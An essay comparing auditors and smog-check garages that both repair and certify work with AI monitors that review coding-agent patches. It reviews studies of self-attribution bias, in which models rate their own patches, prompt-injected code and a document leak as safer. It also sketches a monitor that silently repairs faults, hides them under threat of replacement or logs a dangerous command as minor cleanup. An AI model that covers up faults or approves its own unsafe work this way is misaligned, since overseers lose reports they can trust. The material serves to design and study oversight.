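Auditors often report a weakness after correcting the error it caused. Compliance Week describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 Section 404 filings, of which 360 had adverse opinions on controls. In 192 of those 360, the company had material year-end or auditor-initiated adjustments. To calculate how often auditors report the faults they help to correct, we would also need the number of companies that had material adjustments but received a clean opinion on controls. The American filings don't show this number, but researchers might be able to count such cases using the Chinese records of adjustments.

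### Corrections that embarrass the auditor

The faults discussed so far were the company's own. Correcting an error in accounts that the auditor has already approved also shows that the auditor missed the error or let it through.

Suppose a company reported a profit of $10.4 million last year, its auditor gave a clean opinion, and the right figure turns out to be $10 million. The company and its auditor could judge an error of 4% to be material or immaterial. If they decide it was material, the company must reissue the old accounts and file a special notice with the SEC. If they decide it wasn't, the company can revise the figure in its next set of accounts, where few people may notice. Hogan and Jonas (2016) explain in *The Association between Executive Pay Structure and the Transparency of Restatement Disclosures* that the special notice is more likely to hurt the company, its executives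 and its auditor.

*Do Auditors' Incentives Affect Materiality Assessments of Prior-period Misstatements?* (Christensen, Schmardebeck and Seidel, 2022) found that companies disclosed errors in earlier financial statements less prominently when their auditors faced a greater risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Companies also did so when they were important clients of the auditor. Both effects appeared only when the size of the error left room for judgment and when the local audit office had particular reason to fear more lawsuits or the loss of more clients.

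Those limits make the study better evidence of a motive than a simple link between fees and disclosure would be. If these companies merely preferred to keep things quiet, it isn't obvious why the effect would depend on the circumstances of the auditor's office. Christensen and colleagues also interviewed partners at large international audit firms about how they assess old errors. The interviews helped to identify where bias could enter, but didn't establish that any partner had deliberately played down an error. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted in the Colombian accounting bulletin Contrapartida (2022), the bias may be subconscious.

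Large audit firms have a central group of technical experts, known as professional practice, who advise local partners on difficult judgments. According to the conclusion, involving this group seemed to make auditors more committed to their original position, perhaps because it spread the responsibility. An AI vendor that adds a second monitor to review the first should check that the second sometimes changes the first one's verdicts.

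Lin's *Do Misstatement Correction Disclosures Reflect Impaired Auditor Independence?* found a similar pattern in corrections from 2006 to 2017. Clients that provided more of their auditor's income were more likely to use the quieter forms of correction. Clients whose auditors didn't specialize in their industry were also more likely to use them, but that might reflect the auditors' competence more than their independence.

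Auditors have reason to fear exposure. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* examines errors that auditors had found in earlier years and let companies leave uncorrected. When companies later disclosed these errors under new SEC guidance, investors reacted badly, and their reaction was related to whether the current auditor had waived the error.

But concern for their reputations can also make auditors stricter. *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (2012) studies errors that came to light between 2003 and 2006. Managers are under pressure to waive errors when many analysts follow their companies, but auditors' concern for their reputations weakened the effect of that pressure. Auditors who earned higher audit fees were also less likely to let managers waive material errors.

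Timing may explain the two findings about reputation. Before an auditor signs the accounts, an uncorrected error threatens its reputation, so it has a reason to insist on a correction. After it signs, correcting the error threatens its reputation instead. A developer could create the same reversal by rewarding a monitor for its record of catching faults. The monitor would gain by reporting a faulty patch before delivery, but lose by reporting that it had already passed one.

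### When a new auditor does the work again

A new auditor has no such reason to protect the old opinion. In *Re-doing the audit*, Cho, Lennox and Li (2024) studied cases where a company changes auditors and the new one audits the previous year's accounts again. Every new auditor has to check the opening balances, but a re-audit covers all of the previous year's accounts and ends in a new opinion on them. Cho and colleagues compared the old auditor's last report with the new auditor's first, and found 748 re-audits among 5,299 changes of auditor between 2005 and 2022, or about 14%.

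New auditors were more likely to repeat the work when there were doubts about the old auditor, especially if it had problems with its PCAOB registration or the SEC had barred it from auditing public companies. They were less likely to do so when the old auditor was one of the Big 4. Doubts about the company made surprisingly little difference, unless the old auditor had said it couldn't rely on the company's management. An accounting dispute with the old auditor, for example, didn't make a re-audit more likely, perhaps because the company had persuaded the new auditor that the old one was to blame.

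Re-audits were also more common when the new auditor could expect to win other clients from the old one. If the new auditor finds a serious error, the old auditor's reputation suffers and some of its clients may leave. Cho and colleagues estimated the new auditor's chance of winning those clients from how often companies had moved between the two firms' local offices in the previous five years. In the three years after a re-audit, the new auditor won more of the clients that left the old one.

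This fits a commercial motive quite well, but not perfectly. Two offices that often exchange clients probably audit similar companies, so the new auditor may find the old one's work easier to repeat. Companies had announced only 34 of the re-audits in advance, so auditors seem to have started most of them. Since re-audits didn't bring in higher fees, the auditors must have expected to gain something else. They may have wanted to reduce the risk from a new client, which Cho and colleagues think matters along with the chance of winning business.

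Companies were significantly more likely to restate accounts audited by their old auditor if a new auditor re-audited those accounts. Cho and colleagues avoid a strong causal claim because auditors choose to re-audit riskier companies. However, the link remained after the researchers controlled for earlier restatements, losses and several other signs of risk. Re-audits also delayed the current year's accounts.

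The fee studies that use restatements to measure audit quality miss errors that nobody finds, and errors are probably less likely to be found while a company keeps the same auditor. If consulting makes a company less willing to change auditors, it could therefore make bad audits look better in these studies than they were.

A second monitor could recheck a patch more thoroughly than a new auditor can recheck a year's accounts, because it can read exactly the code that the first monitor read, if the shop kept it, whereas the auditor can't go back and count last December's stock. The shop would still have to give the second monitor a reason to look. It could reward the monitor for finding faults that the first one missed, much as the hope of winning clients motivates an auditor, but it would need to confirm those faults before giving the reward.

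### Whether inspection leads to more reports

Regulators can also check the auditor. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) begins with the drop in the rate of adverse opinions on internal controls among Big 4 clients, from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. The SEC wondered whether companies had fixed their weaknesses or auditors had stopped finding and reporting them.

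To find out, DeFond and Lennox looked separately at companies that later restated their accounts for those years, since their controls had evidently failed. The rate of adverse opinions among these companies fell from 19.9% to 3.8%, almost exactly the same proportional drop as among all clients. Some of the remaining weaknesses may have been harder to spot, as in the tax advice example, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a fivefold drop. Auditors were probably missing or withholding more weaknesses than before.

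In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. DeFond and Lennox studied 13,933 of these opinions, for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They calculated the share of each audit firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had criticized the work on controls, and tested whether the firm's later opinions changed. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

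Firms that received more criticism later issued more adverse opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a report with little criticism (10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with a lot (90th percentile).

Criticized auditors may simply have become harsher with everyone. DeFond and Lennox answer that companies with misstated accounts became more likely to receive adverse opinions after critical inspections, but general harshness would have that effect too. The Big 4's figures are weak evidence against this explanation. Between 2010 and 2013, the rate of adverse opinions nearly doubled among all their clients, from 1.9% to 3.6%, but rose somewhat faster among those with misstated accounts, from 3.8% to 9.0%.

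Giving harsher opinions wouldn't have helped auditors in their inspections. Inspectors judged how auditors had tested the controls and never criticized a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection didn't do better in it. Audit fees also rose after critical inspections at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those auditors were doing more work.

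The study provides less evidence on whether auditors had been hiding weaknesses they knew about. Inspectors found inadequate testing of controls in 17% of the audits they examined, but poor assessment of known weaknesses in only 2%. Inspection therefore seems to have worked mainly by making auditors look harder. The Chinese duty to disclose control weaknesses may have reduced detection, perhaps because it made the consequences of finding a weakness worse while no one checked how hard the auditor had looked. An inspector of AI monitors could examine which inputs a monitor tried on a sample of patches, including patches it approved, instead of counting its reports.

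### What records would separate fixed from hidden

Researchers who study auditors can usually see only whether the auditor reported a weakness and whether the company later restated its accounts. The online shop could learn much more if it kept the agent's original patches, the delivered versions and the monitor's logs, and had an independent monitor check both versions of a random sample of patches.

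| Original patch | Delivered patch | Monitor's log | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Sound | Fault recorded | The monitor repaired the fault and reported it |
| Faulty | Sound | Nothing | The monitor repaired the fault silently |
| Faulty | Faulty | Fault recorded | The monitor reported the fault but nobody fixed it |
| Faulty | Faulty | Nothing | The monitor missed the fault or kept quiet about it |
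| Sound | Sound | Nothing | There was nothing to report |

Suppose the monitor's reports fall from 50 a month to 20 after the shop lets it make repairs. If the outside check finds that only about 20 original patches were faulty, the agent has improved. If it finds that 50 were faulty, and the 30 unreported patches were sound when delivered, the monitor has been repairing them without reporting them. If those 30 were still faulty when delivered, the monitor has either become worse at finding faults or stopped reporting them.

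These records would not include faults that the monitor prevented by advising the agent before it finished the patch. De Simone and colleagues think tax services help in this way. Rather than guess at the effect of advice from a fall in reports, the shop could measure it by letting the monitor advise on a random half of the agent's tasks. If the original patches from that half contain fewer faults than those from the other half, the advice works.

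Distinguishing missed faults from hidden ones takes another experiment. The shop could give the 30 unreported patches to two groups of fresh copies of the monitor, with instructions that differ only in what happens after a report. One group would be told that reports have no consequences, and the other that engineers replace monitors that report too often. If the first group flags 25 of the patches on average and the second flags 10, the threat of replacement is suppressing reports of faults that the monitor can detect. If both groups flag only 5, the monitor probably can't detect most of the faults. However, a monitor that has learned in training to keep quiet might do so under either set of instructions, so low scores in both groups wouldn't rule out that it is hiding faults.

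The shop should also check how the log describes each fault. A monitor that let a dangerous database command through last week could correct it today and record the change as a minor cleanup, much as a company can revise an old figure without reissuing its accounts. An independent monitor or an engineer could judge how serious the fault was by comparing the code before and after the fix, without seeing the first monitor's description.

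## Vehicle inspection stations that test and repair

All the auditors in the studies so far could propose corrections, so there was no comparison group of auditors who could only report. Car inspection in the United States has such a group. New Jersey began testing cars' exhaust in 1974, and many other states followed. Inspectors at a test-only station may not repair anything, so a driver whose car fails has to take it to a garage and come back. A test-and-repair station is usually an ordinary garage, whose staff can fail a car, fix it and certify their own repair.

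According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Inspection/Maintenance Program Requirements* (1992), 10% to 30% of cars cause most vehicle pollution, and it is rarely obvious which ones. An inspection program therefore does little good if inspectors pass those cars.

### The 50% discount

The 1992 rule made 83 of the more polluted areas, in 23 states, adopt stricter inspection programs. States earned credits for the pollution that each feature of a program should prevent. The part that caused the most trouble gave a network of test-and-repair stations only half as many credits for its tailpipe tests as a test-only network, according to *Air Pollution* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. If a state with test-and-repair stations expected its tests to prevent 20 tons of pollution a day, it could count only 10, and might have to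 make up the rest with stricter limits on factories.

EPA based the discount partly on covert audits, in which undercover officials bring in a car set to fail. A similar test for an AI monitor would be to plant a faulty patch. EPA reported that these audits typically found improper testing half the time at test-and-repair stations. It described quality control at test-only stations as "usually much better" but gave no figure. EPA also drew on special studies and on roadside surveys, which checked more than 62,000 vehicles for removed or altered emission controls between 1978 and 1990.

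EPA argued that test-and-repair stations have an inherent conflict of interest. As GAO summarizes the argument, an inspector might pass a car that pollutes too much because the driver is a regular customer, or because the station had already repaired the car's emission controls. Accountants would call the second reason a self-review threat. The audits showed how often inspectors tested cars improperly, but not for which of these reasons.

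A federal appeals court upheld the discount in 1994, citing "ample evidence". When GAO reviewed the issue two years later, EPA had done no new audits or roadside surveys since issuing the rule, and its officials thought the court's decision made them unnecessary. Of the 23 states, only California and Georgia had produced relevant data.

Ordinary state audits didn't allow a fair comparison of the two types of station. New Jersey audited each of its 35 test-only stations twice a year, but it chose test-and-repair stations for audit mainly because of complaints, low failure rates or other signs of trouble. Comparing the results would have made test-and-repair stations look worse even if the two types were equally good on average.

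Critics in California disputed the discount. In 1994 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found no empirical basis for requiring states to separate testing from repair. The next year a state review committee pointed out that EPA's own surveys showed little difference in tampering between the two kinds of network. It also objected that EPA had never explained how it turned audit results into a 50% discount. The objection was fair, because an inspector can skip a step and still fail a dirty car, and a car that wrongly passes may be only slightly over the limit. EPA replied that the California studies used unsound methods.

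A researcher at Georgia Tech estimated that test-only programs achieved 50% to 90% of the benefit that EPA's model predicted, and test-and-repair programs 40% to 80%. If that is right, test-only programs are probably better on average, but a program's type is a weak predictor of how well it works.

Congress banned the automatic discount in November 1995 and gave states 18 months to collect evidence on their own programs. EPA (2000) removed the discount from the rule but kept the power to reduce a program's credits based on its results. Missouri's environmental agency still thought test-and-repair programs were prone to inaccuracy and fraud, but accepted that the law required the change. The car dealers' association had wanted this change since before 1992.

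Congress was responding to states that wanted more freedom, so the repeal isn't evidence that the two types work equally well. *Network type and program evaluation* (2011), a later rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets each state choose its type of network. A state that relies on many small test-and-repair stations must show that its program is as effective as it claims.

### Why garages help cars pass

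Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that California's garages tended to fail too few cars, although a garage that sells repairs might be expected to fail too many. State officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. Hubbard compared these tests with inspections of similar cars at private garages and concluded that the private inspectors' actions cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. For example, an inspector could warm up the engine before measuring the exhaust or be lenient about the parts under the hood.

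The reason seems to be repeat business. In a follow-up paper, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) studied 7,519 cars inspected at 29 firms in Fresno in 1992, and traced 2,704 of them to an inspection two years earlier. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car each month would eventually reduce a firm's profit from inspections by $46.71 a month. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month.

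So failing an extra car pays only if the garage makes more than about $47 on the repair. California limited these earnings by letting drivers get a waiver if the repairs would cost more than a set amount, between $50 and $350 depending on the car's age. The $47 doesn't include other work, such as new brakes, that the garage loses when an annoyed driver goes elsewhere.

One exception in the 1998 study suggests that inspectors' motives affected the results. Late-model cars were no less likely to fail at new-car dealers than in the state's tests. Warranties covered emission repairs on these cars, so a failure cost the driver little and the manufacturer paid the dealer for the work. Both these dealers and the lenient garages could make repairs, so the power to repair can't explain the difference between them.

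Chain stores, which could also make repairs, failed far more cars than independent garages did, and firms with more inspectors failed more cars than firms with fewer. Hubbard suggests that an inspector in a large shop gains little personally when a customer comes back.

Tune-ups may account for part of the gap between 40% and 20%, since drivers can have a car tuned before an inspection but not before a surprise roadside test. That would also fit the warranty exception, because a driver with a warranty has no reason to pay for a tune-up first. It doesn't explain as well why chain stores are strict, unless their customers are less likely to get tune-ups beforehand.

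### What California's roadside tests found

By the late 1990s California had both types of station. *Smog Check Station Performance Analysis* (Klausmeier, Kishan and colleagues, 2000) compared them using roadside tests from February 1997 to October 1999. State inspectors pulled cars over with the help of the highway patrol and measured their exhaust. They tested 5,056 cars that had not yet had the state's new inspection and 3,444 that had. These were separate samples, so the study compares average emissions instead of following each car.

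| Reduction after inspection | Test-only | Test-and-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, all cars | 34% | 17% |
| Carbon monoxide, all cars | 36% | 19% |
| Nitrogen oxides, all cars | 22% | 8% |
| Hydrocarbons, cars that first failed | 62% | 29% |
| Carbon monoxide, cars that first failed | 67% | 50% |
| Nitrogen oxides, cars that first failed | 38% | 16% |
| Share of cars with a faulty gas cap | about 65% | about 65% |

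The state sent the cars most likely to fail to test-only stations, which could make those stations look more effective because dirtier cars have more room to improve. Klausmeier and colleagues therefore looked separately at cars from 1980 to 1986, which were dirty as a group whichever type of station inspected them. Before inspection, the two groups had almost the same hydrocarbon levels, 114 parts per million for test-only and 112 for test-and-repair. Afterward, the levels were 72 for test-only and 98 for test-and-repair. The share of these cars that failed roadside tests dropped from 48% to 31% for test-only stations, but only from 44% to 38% for test-and-repair stations. Each group had hundreds of cars, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

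Drivers' choice of station is a more serious problem. About half the cars at test-only stations were there by the driver's choice, and drivers who want to avoid repairs can look for a lenient garage. These drivers may also neglect their cars, which would make test-and-repair stations look worse than they are.

But the study also compared regular inspections of cars that had already failed a roadside test. Test-only stations failed these cars about twice as often as test-and-repair stations did. A few owners may have repaired their cars between the two tests, but that would explain the whole gap only if such repairs were much more common among owners who chose test-and-repair stations.

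The results for cars that initially failed matter most for the question of repair, because at a test-and-repair station the same business could do the work and then approve it. Mechanics may do better repairs when they know another station will check the work. Or test-and-repair stations may have approved cars that were still dirty, for instance by "clean piping", which means measuring a clean car's exhaust in place of the dirty one's. The study's data don't show which explanation is right, and its "after" samples are small, with 93 cars from test-only stations and 206 from the others. Either explanation would be a reason not to let a repairer approve its own work.

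The gas-cap result suggests that the conflict of interest isn't always a problem. A cap either holds pressure or doesn't, so inspectors probably had little room to be lenient. A new cap is also cheap, so drivers probably had little reason to want leniency.

### Strict and lenient garages

A station that fails few cars may be lenient, or its customers may have clean cars. To distinguish the two, Klausmeier and colleagues calculated how many cars each station should have failed, given the cars it inspected. Suppose a station inspects 400 cars and should fail 20% of them but fails only 12%. Chance would usually move the rate by about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points is very unlikely to be luck.

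After ranking the stations this way, they used the roadside tests to check whether the ranking reflected real differences in emissions. Hydrocarbon emissions fell by 44% at the strictest quarter of test-and-repair stations and didn't fall at all at the most lenient quarter. Among cars from 1980 to 1986, those from the strictest quarter averaged 72 parts per million after inspection, close to the 67 for test-only stations. Comparing the best garages with all test-only stations favors the garages, but it does show that a station can make repairs and still inspect cars properly. Only 21% of test-and-repair stations ranked in the top quarter of all stations, however, compared with about 60% of test-only stations.

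A mechanic can fix a car before the official test, so that it passes and no failure goes on record. A garage that regularly made such silent repairs would report few failures and send out clean cars. The most lenient quarter of stations reported few failures, but the roadside tests showed that their cars were no cleaner afterward, which the stations' own records could not have shown. Silent repair therefore can't be the main reason for their low failure rates.

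### Repair, customers and the number of stations

The California results favor test-only stations, but the National Academies' *Vehicle Inspection and Maintenance Programs* (2001) found no rigorous comparison showing that fraud affects more cars in decentralized programs, which rely on many small stations that usually make repairs. Regulators catch more stations cheating in these programs partly because there are more stations. One busy, dishonest test-only site could affect as many tests as dozens of dishonest garages.

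The committee's statement and the roadside study don't contradict each other, because the statement was about fraud and the study measured pollution. But a test-only network usually differs from a test-and-repair network in more than the ban on repairs. A state or a single contractor often runs it from a few large sites, which are easier to supervise. It may also depend less on pleasing drivers, particularly if they can't have their cars tested elsewhere.

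EPA seems to have regarded repair as more of a problem than the number of stations. EPA's *I/M Costs, Benefits, and Impacts* (1992) exempted networks with many independent operators from the discount if the operators made no repairs, sold no parts and gave drivers no referrals. In 2000 EPA let test-only stations sell gasoline and packaged oil, but still not car parts or service. These rules reflected EPA's judgment about where conflicts of interest begin, but EPA had not measured the effect of each activity.

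Both types of station in California worked under the same state program, so comparing them partly removes the difference in supervision, but not the difference in customers. Hubbard's results suggest that the difference in customers matters, and they also make the effect of a ban on repairs harder to predict. A garage that can't sell repairs loses its reason to fail cars but still wants drivers to come back, so a ban could make it more lenient. On the other hand, it would have no repair business to lose by annoying a driver, and no repairs of its own to approve.

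To isolate the effect of repair, a state would have to assign cars to stations at random, allow only some stations to make repairs, and pay every station the same fee regardless of how many cars it failed. None of the studies did this. The evidence suggests that test-and-repair stations in California did worse on average, probably in large part because they wanted to keep customers.

Separating testing from repair has a drawback too. The National Academies describe a "ping-pong" effect, in which a car fails at a test-only station, goes to a garage for repair, and fails again when it returns. A garage with its own test equipment can check the repair before the driver leaves. Separation also doesn't stop unnecessary work, since a repair-only shop can still sell a driver more repairs than the car needs.

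### What carries over to an AI monitor

Hubbard's main explanation doesn't apply if the online shop sends every patch to the same monitor, because the monitor then has no customers to lose. It would apply if engineers could replace a monitor that reported too many faults, as in some of the earlier examples. The shop can prevent this by assigning the monitor rather than letting engineers choose it, much as California told the owners of high-risk cars which type of station to use.

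The warranty exception is one reason to let monitors make repairs. An engineer who has to rewrite every patch that fails may press the monitor to be lenient, as a driver facing a repair bill might press an inspector. If the monitor can fix the patch instead, much of that pressure should disappear. However, a car that failed at a dealer still had a failure on its record, so the exception doesn't show that a monitor would record the faults it fixed.

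EPA's other concern, that a station will approve its own repairs, doesn't depend on customers. The results for cars that failed their first test are the closest evidence here on whether a monitor should have the final say on a patch it has rewritten, and they suggest it shouldn't. But the mechanics had money at stake, while a model might approve its own bad repair for a different reason, such as not recognizing the mistake. Inspection data can't show how often that would happen.

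The roadside test is the easiest part to apply to AI monitors, because it works whatever the inspector's motives are. The shop's equivalent is the independent check of original and delivered patches described earlier. This check would give a better comparison than California's because it covers the same patch before and after repair, while the state had to compare different cars.

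## Experiments on people and AI models judging their own work

A mechanic who approves a bad repair may want to keep a customer, or may not see what is wrong with it. Roadside tests can't distinguish these reasons. Experiments can come closer, because researchers can show people the same work and change only who appears to have done it. Accounting researchers have run a few experiments on how auditors' other roles affect their judgment, and AI researchers have run many more on how models judge their own work.

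### Auditors who do other work for a client

In *Do auditor-provided nonaudit services improve audit effectiveness?*, Joe and Vandervelde (2007) gave auditors papers from a consulting job that contained signs of risk at the client. Some auditors did the consulting task themselves. Others only read the finished papers, which the researchers said came from either a colleague or another firm.

Auditors who had done the task rated the audit as riskier than auditors who had only read the papers, and the papers warranted the higher rating. The readers showed no sign of having learned from the papers, even when they thought a colleague had written them. In this experiment, then, only the people who did the work gained the knowledge spillover. A developer who has one copy of a model repair patches and a second copy read the log might lose the benefit in the same way. Giving the second copy a complete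 record of the repair might not help, because the auditors who showed no sign of learning also had the papers in front of them.

But the experiment also found that auditors identified fewer fraud risk factors when their own firm had done the consulting than when a different firm had. Joe and Vandervelde suggest that the auditors were less skeptical of clients their firm had advised. The auditors may also have assumed that their colleagues had already raised any serious concern, which would be just as bad for investors.

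Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler set up small laboratory markets for *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (2018). Participants playing managers produced assets, sold them to buyers, and hired auditors to verify their reports of what the assets were worth. In one version the auditors only audited. In another they also consulted for the managers they audited, and in a third they consulted only for managers they didn't audit. The third version tested a worry at the PCAOB that a firm's consulting culture could make its auditors too cooperative even with clients who buy no consulting. The journal accepted the design before the experiment was complete, so the researchers couldn't present an analysis they chose afterward as the planned one.

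The planned analysis found no difference in audit quality between the three versions, but quality varied more when auditors also consulted. An unplanned analysis suggests that consulting may have made auditors more cooperative with managers, which improved audits when the manager wanted a good one and harmed them when the manager didn't. These opposite effects could help explain why the fee studies find so little on average, though someone would need to repeat the experiment to confirm them. Researchers could test AI monitors similarly by varying whether the engineer asks for every fault or is in a hurry to ship.

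Internal auditors are a closer match for a monitor that also makes repairs, because companies often have them help design the controls they later assess. *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) examined how memory and bias affect their objectivity. *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?* (Church and Schneider) tested whether people who help design a system are reluctant to find fault with it, and found that internal auditors who had helped with the design stayed objective.

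*The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* reports less reassuring results from a different task, judging whether inventory is obsolete when one company is buying another. The buyer gains if the seller's inventory looks obsolete, because that lowers the price. Internal auditors thought the inventory was more likely to be obsolete when they were advising the buyer than when they were advising the seller. External auditors judged it objectively whichever side they advised. But the internal auditors were favoring their employer, not defending their own earlier work, so the result is more evidence of bias from loyalty than of bias from self-review.

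The experiments on auditors therefore provide less support for a pure self-review threat than one might expect from IESBA's rules. Psychologists have more general evidence for it. People put more into a failing plan because they started it, and they remember the options they chose more favorably than the ones they rejected.

Being an insider can also help a checker. In *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, Burt (2014) argues that employees are likely to tell an internal auditor about weaknesses they would keep from an outsider, especially severe ones. A monitor that works in the same conversation as the coding agent has a similar advantage because it can see what the agent was asked to do and what it tried first. However, experiments on AI models show that this closeness can also have drawbacks.

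### How models rate their own patches

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 or 2025. They found that a model often rates an action as safer or more correct when the action appears to be its own, a tendency they call self-attribution bias.

A conversation with a language model consists of the user's turns, which contain instructions and material, and the assistant's turns, which contain what the model wrote. The online shop can have a model check its own patch in three ways. The shop can start a new conversation and paste the patch into a user's turn. It can continue the original conversation, where the patch is in the assistant's previous turn, and ask how good the patch is. Or it can ask the model from the start to write a patch and rate it in the same answer.

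Khullar and colleagues use the term implicit attribution for cases where the layout of a continued conversation or a single answer implies that the model wrote the patch. Explicit attribution is a direct statement, such as "you wrote this".

The researchers also varied who had actually written the work. In an on-policy test, a model judges something it produced itself. In an off-policy test, the work comes from somewhere else, and researchers may insert it into the conversation where the model's own answer would normally be. Developers often test monitors off-policy so that they can give every monitor the same fixed set of examples.

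In the main coding test, the models wrote patches for real problems in open-source software from the SWE-bench benchmark. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so there would be plenty of faulty patches to judge.

They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting a tie as half. A monitor that always rates working patches higher scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

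When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one answer. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, but about 8 or 11 in 100 when the patches appeared as its own.

Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, perhaps partly because the working patches were already rated highly and had little room to rise. Whatever the reason, this is a problem for a monitor, because the extra leniency goes mostly to the patches it is supposed to stop.

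Another test closely resembles the shop's problem with its database command. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and contained instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a command open to the same kind of attack. An instruction hidden in material that a model reads is called a prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own.

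Some individual ratings changed even more. In a simulation where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### What causes the leniency

The gap was often much smaller or absent when the patch came from another model. With GPT-5's patches placed in Claude Sonnet 4's own turns, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats. This suggests that the wording of the fresh-context prompt doesn't explain the gap. Asking a model to rate "a proposed patch" may sound more like a request for criticism than asking how good the patch above is, but that difference should affect patches from any model equally.

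That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so it can't show on its own that models are lenient toward their own work. Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's work in many combinations, and the leniency was concentrated where the judge and the author were the same model. This suggests that the models recognize their own work in some way, though the researchers leave the question of how to future research.

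The lack of bias in off-policy tests could easily mislead a developer. The shop might, for example, test its monitor on another model's patches, find that faulty ones score about 3 out of 10 and working ones about 8, and decide to approve anything above 6. If the monitor then rates its own faulty patches at 5 on average, many will score above 6 and go live. The test would not have revealed this problem because it included none of the monitor's own patches.

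Off-policy tests don't always miss the bias. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier report on the research, says that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Results for essays were less clear. Khullar and colleagues report that models were more often lenient than harsh toward essays presented as their own, but their ranking of the ten models by average change shows seven being harsher toward their own essays.

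Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases. They think this may be because the long reasoning made the finished patch look less like something the model had just written.

The tests were short and fairly simple. A real coding agent may work through hundreds of turns, and its software may replace the early ones with a summary to save space. Khullar and colleagues didn't study whether the bias persists under those conditions.

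### Telling a model who the author is

Simply stating who wrote a patch had little effect on ratings in these experiments. When the patch was in a user's turn, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the monitor, another model or nobody.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They tested ten mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because every selection came from the same list, a judge couldn't recognize its own selections by their writing style.

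The researchers took selections that a judge had rated about equally without labels and asked the judge to rate them again, this time labeled as its own or another model's. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher ratings with the "own" label, and six of them both raised their ratings for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

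The two studies found effects of similar size. Chae and colleagues found a shift of 0.43 on a scale that spans six points, or about 7% of the range, and Khullar and colleagues found a shift of half a point out of 10, or 5%. Chae and colleagues call their effect a bias, while Khullar and colleagues call theirs weak, mostly because they had a much larger effect to compare it with. The tasks also differ, because a set of story ingredients has no right answer and a patch either passes its tests or fails. Labels probably matter more when a judge has little other evidence.

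When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The label slightly lowered the feasibility score, so it didn't make judges more generous on every criterion.

### Preferring one's own answers

Many earlier studies tested whether a model prefers its own answers to those of other models, a tendency called self-preference. This is a different question from whether a model changes its verdict on one piece of work, and the evidence for self-preference has weakened.

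A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To rule this out, recent studies look at cases where the model's answer was the worse of the two. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these cases tend to involve hard questions. A model that got a question wrong may not be able to judge the answers to it either, and if it is guessing, it will often choose its own by chance.

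To test whether AI judges favor their own answers, researchers replaced a judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge chose it. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answer about 34% of the time, but preferred other models' wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answer about 44% of the time, 23 points more often than it preferred equally bad answers from other models. Across 16 models, a judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, so the bias is real for some models but usually much smaller than researchers had thought.

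Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their story ingredients. Seven of the ten judges gave their own unlabeled selections higher average ratings. The preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges. Those two hardly distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings falling on two neighboring scores.

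A company that buys its agent and monitor from one vendor might also worry that related models favor each other, and the evidence on this is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images and found that all of them favored their own output. Among the models based on Alibaba's Qwen, judges showed some favoritism toward another model in the group in nine of 12 pairings. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models respond safely to children, found no strong sign that its judges went easier on models from their own family.

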